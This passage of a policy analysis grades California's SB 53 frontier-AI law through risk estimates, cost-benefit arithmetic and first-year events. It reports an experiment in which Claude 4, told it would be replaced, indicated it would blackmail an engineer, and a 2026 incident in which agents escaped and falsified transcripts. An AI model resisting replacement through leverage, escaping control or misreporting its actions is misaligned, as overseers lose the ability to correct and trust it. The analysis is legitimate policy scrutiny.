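The committee's analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four possible pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also explained how to find DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. In another case the committee cited, researchers modified a drug-discovery system to favor toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons within six hours. The committee also cited a 2025 finding by Anthropic, whose researchers told Claude 4 that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model indicated that it would blackmail the engineer.

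These findings are evidence that some steps toward a catastrophe are possible, but they don't show how likely the whole sequence is. The students produced plans but no pathogens, the drug-discovery system was not a frontier model, and the blackmail took place in an experiment. The committee acknowledged that experts disagree about the danger from rogue AI and that the body of evidence was small but growing.

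The committee never estimated the probability of a catastrophe. It repeated a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much computing power in training by 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. This partly provides the trajectory analysis Newsom had asked for, but it forecasts the computing power used to train models, not the harm they might cause.

The working group had advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI models add to what already exists. If the yearly chance that terrorists release a deadly pathogen were 0.2% without AI models and 0.3% with them, the marginal risk would be 0.1 percentage points. A law that only makes AI models safer couldn't remove more than that. The committee replied that a search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can guide a user through making one.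 That is a good reason to think the marginal risk is above zero, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

The record contains an argument about baseline risk but no numerical estimate. Legislators would have struggled to find a reliable one. Murray and colleagues' model of AI-assisted cyberattacks came too late, since it used AI systems from October 2025. But legislators could have asked several forecasters and developers for a range of estimates and published their disagreements.

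### How the law was supposed to help

In its letter of support, Anthropic gave the clearest account of how SB 53 would help. It wrote that the law would formalize what it and many other frontier companies already did, and that without it, competition might lead them to cut back on safety and disclosure. Anthropic had a commercial interest in holding its rivals to practices it was already paying for, but its argument could still be right.

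The working group thought required disclosure could help in another way, by letting governments and outside experts respond to risks sooner. Tobacco companies knew that smoking causes lung cancer and concealed it, and AI developers likewise know more about their models' risks than anyone else.

Both mechanisms depend on someone noticing when a developer breaks its promises or hides a result. After legislators removed the audits, the state had few ways to find out. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, wrote in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would rest on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It published this after the signing, but anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from the September text. If a developer could save $10 million by skipping a test it had promised, and the state had a 10% chance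 of finding out, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They argued that small companies can also build dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size for the same reason. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that a focus on the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. His warning also applies to SB 53, which he signed and which has the same computing threshold. The trade groups' objection is weaker for developers above that threshold, since even those with little revenue must report incidents, but the law does not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

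The same groups warned that the law could backfire. Developers would have to send the state summaries of the risks from unreleased models, and criminals or foreign governments might steal those summaries. The bill required the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the summaries, to limit access to staff who need it. Again, neither side estimated how likely a theft was or how much a thief could learn from a summary.

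### Benefits and costs

The legislature's analyses contain nothing on how much the law would reduce risk. Anthropic's letter makes this omission more serious, because a law that requires what companies already do can be credited only with preventing them from backsliding.

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated that the bill would cost the state's Department of Justice $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterward, for eight staff and outside consultants. Planning the computing cluster would cost another $2.5 million. These figures were for the July version of the bill, in which the department would have handled incident reports. The September amendments gave that job to the Office of Emergency Services.

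The Appropriations Committee left out developers' costs because its task was to estimate the effect on the state's finances. The business groups objected to quarterly reports and to a $1 million penalty for a possible paperwork error, but the parts of their letter that the privacy committee printed contain no estimate of compliance costs.

A rough calculation shows which missing numbers mattered. If ten large developers each spent $3 million a year on work they would not otherwise have done, and the state spent $2 million a year, the law would cost $32 million a year. It would break even if it lowered the yearly probability of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.032 percentage points.

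Suppose also that the risk is 1% a year as long as developers keep their current precautions. There is a 20% chance that competition will make them cut corners, which would raise the risk to 1.5%, and the law halves that chance to 10%. It lowers the risk by

0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 percentage points

which is worth $50 million a year. If the chance of corner-cutting was only 10% to begin with, the benefit is $25 million and the law is not worth its cost on this ground alone. Legislators who wanted to know whether SB 53 was a good bet should therefore have asked how likely developers were to abandon their precautions. Anthropic had raised the possibility, and the developers' own safety staff could have offered an opinion.

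The law might also be worthwhile because of what the state learns from it. The privacy committee quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report that early measures might prove unnecessary, while waiting could leave society unprepared. Suppose legislators later consider a rule that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk of a $100 billion catastrophe. They think the annual risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. If it is 1%, the rule prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, for a net benefit of $300 million. If it is 0.1%, the rule prevents $50 million, for a net loss of $150 million. Without more evidence, they should adopt the rule, because its average net benefit is $75 million a year.

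If legislators could learn from developers' reports which risk was the true one, they would adopt the rule only in the first case, and the average gain would be $150 million. The reports would be worth $75 million a year, more than twice the assumed cost of SB 53, even if SB 53 itself prevented no harm. Real reports will rarely be that conclusive. If they had a 50% chance of showing which risk was the true one, they would be worth $37.5 million a year, still slightly more than the law's assumed cost.

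### What would count against the law

The legislature set no target for SB 53 to meet, but it required annual reports, the first of which are due on January 1, 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will summarize critical safety incidents, the Attorney General will summarize whistleblowers' reports, and the Department of Technology will recommend changes to how the law defines the models and developers it covers.

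These reports could be the basis of a test, but the incident summary will be hard to interpret. If the office reports no incidents, developers may have had none, or they may have had a dozen thefts and escapes that they did not have to report because nobody was injured. The summaries will also be anonymous and aggregated, so a reader who sees four incidents won't be able to tell whether one developer had all four.

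### Grading the decision

Passing SB 53 was probably a sound decision compared with passing no law. Its costs were likely to be small next to the losses it was meant to prevent, its mechanisms were plausible, and the state stood to learn something useful. This conclusion rests on assumptions the legislature never wrote down. A legislator who thought developers would have kept their precautions anyway, and that their reports would contain little of value, could reasonably have voted no. Eight senators voted no in September 2025, and nothing in the record proved them wrong.

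The September amendments deserve a lower grade. They saved developers some trouble and made the law's effects much harder to see. The reporting of incidents that hurt nobody was the greatest loss, because nuclear regulators had learned from such incidents since 1979 and legislators could have consulted them. The working group had recommended independent evaluation as well. (It did not endorse any bill, according to the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, so its members share neither the credit nor the blame for the final text.)

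There may have been a good political reason to accept the amendments, since Newsom had already vetoed one bill. Suppose the July version would have removed twice as much risk as the final one but had a 50% chance of a veto, against 10%. The July version's expected benefit would have been 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the final version's 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the choice would have been close. Someone judging Wiener's strategy would need to know how likely he thought a veto of each version was.

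### Evidence from the law's first year

Events since the signing can show that the estimates behind SB 53 were wrong and justify amending it. They should change how we judge the decision to adopt it only if they reveal something legislators could have known in September 2025. One can check this by asking whether a critic could have made the same complaint the day before Newsom signed.

SB 53 contains no rule about how to isolate a test. It requires a large developer to describe how it manages risks from its own use of its models and then to do what it has described. The law was already in force when Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, so someone may count the attack as a failure of SB 53. But whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what it committed to in its framework, which an investigator could check.

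The attack also shows how little the law requires developers to report. Nobody was injured, so the escape does not count as a loss of control under the statute. Only the provision on models that deceive their developer could have required OpenAI to report it. Its agents falsified some of their transcripts, but lawyers could argue over whether this demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". It is fair to criticize the legislature for this gap because it was visible in the September text. The attack makes the gap easier to explain but does not strengthen the case against the original decision.

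The same applies to the complaint in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with other duties who comes across a hidden test result may have to rely on older laws, which mainly protect people who report illegal conduct. The committee had warned legislators before the vote that the bill would not protect outside testers and auditors.

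The rapid growth in models' hacking ability during 2026 is a reason to revise SB 53, but not to lower the grade of the people who wrote it, because experts' forecasts were too low as well. The grade could change if a lawsuit uncovered a memo showing that, in August 2025, a developer had estimated the risk of a major cyberattack at 5% a year. If legislators had seen the memo and ignored it, they would deserve a lower grade for having weakened the bill. If the developer had hidden it, the developer would be at fault, and the memo would strengthen the case for having required disclosure.

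Eleven months without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence than the five quiet years in the earlier example. Wiener himself said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also said that companies' opposition showed the legislation was "actually doing something". Opposition is evidence that a law burdens companies, or that they expect it to, but they would also oppose a burdensome law that did no good.

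Policy researchers have mostly discussed the law's design. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* takes a similar view but adds that the law's value will depend on how the state carries it out. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call SB 53 a critical first step but put more weight on what is missing. They want California to build up independent evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that can fully automate AI research.

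Bailey's reason was as good in September 2025 as it is now, so it counts in favor of the original decision. Most of the Carnegie proposals concern what California should do next. The proposal for better information about incidents also bears on the original decision, because legislators had restricted that information themselves.

The Carnegie group's members know the law unusually well, but they are not neutral judges of it, since they have reason to hope that people will think it was a good idea. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the 2025 working group and co-wrote the new report, and Scott Singer contributed to both reports. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another co-writer of the new report now works for the Office of Emergency Services. The group disclosed these moves.

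### The documents a legislature would need

For each of the five questions, the table lists the evidence California's legislature had and a document that would have let someone judging the law later answer the question.

| Question | What the record has | What a legislature should produce |
|---|---|---|
| What is the baseline risk? | Arguments and experiments | Yearly probabilities for each main kind of catastrophe, as ranges, from at least two groups working separately |
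| How would the law lower it? | Arguments | A list of the steps by which each duty prevents harm, and of the ways it could backfire |
| By how much? | Nothing | Low and high estimates, compared with what developers would do without the law |
| At what cost? | A number for the state and complaints from business | An estimate that includes developers and the people who use their models |
| What would show the claim wrong? | Nothing, though the law requires annual reports | A list of what the state will measure, when, and which results would count as failure |

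These documents can be short, and the estimates can disagree. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk at 2% and another at 0.01%, a page with both estimates and the reasons for each would be more useful to a judge in 2035 than an average of the two. The legislature should keep opponents' submissions in full, including any estimates it rejects, because they are the best evidence of what its members could have known.

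Developers hold much of the information needed for the first and third documents, and they may not want to publish it. A legislature could ask for it in confidence and publish a summary. California is in a better position to do this than it was in 2025, because large developers now have to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use. An official who read a year of those summaries could say whether developers had strengthened or weakened their precautions, which is the information SB 53's supporters most needed.

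Each document also has to describe the bill that legislators vote on. By September 13, the only published California figures for enforcement costs available to the privacy committee were for a bill with audits, larger penalties and a different agency in charge of incident reports. When legislators rewrite a bill in its last week or two, someone should at least list the estimates that no longer apply.
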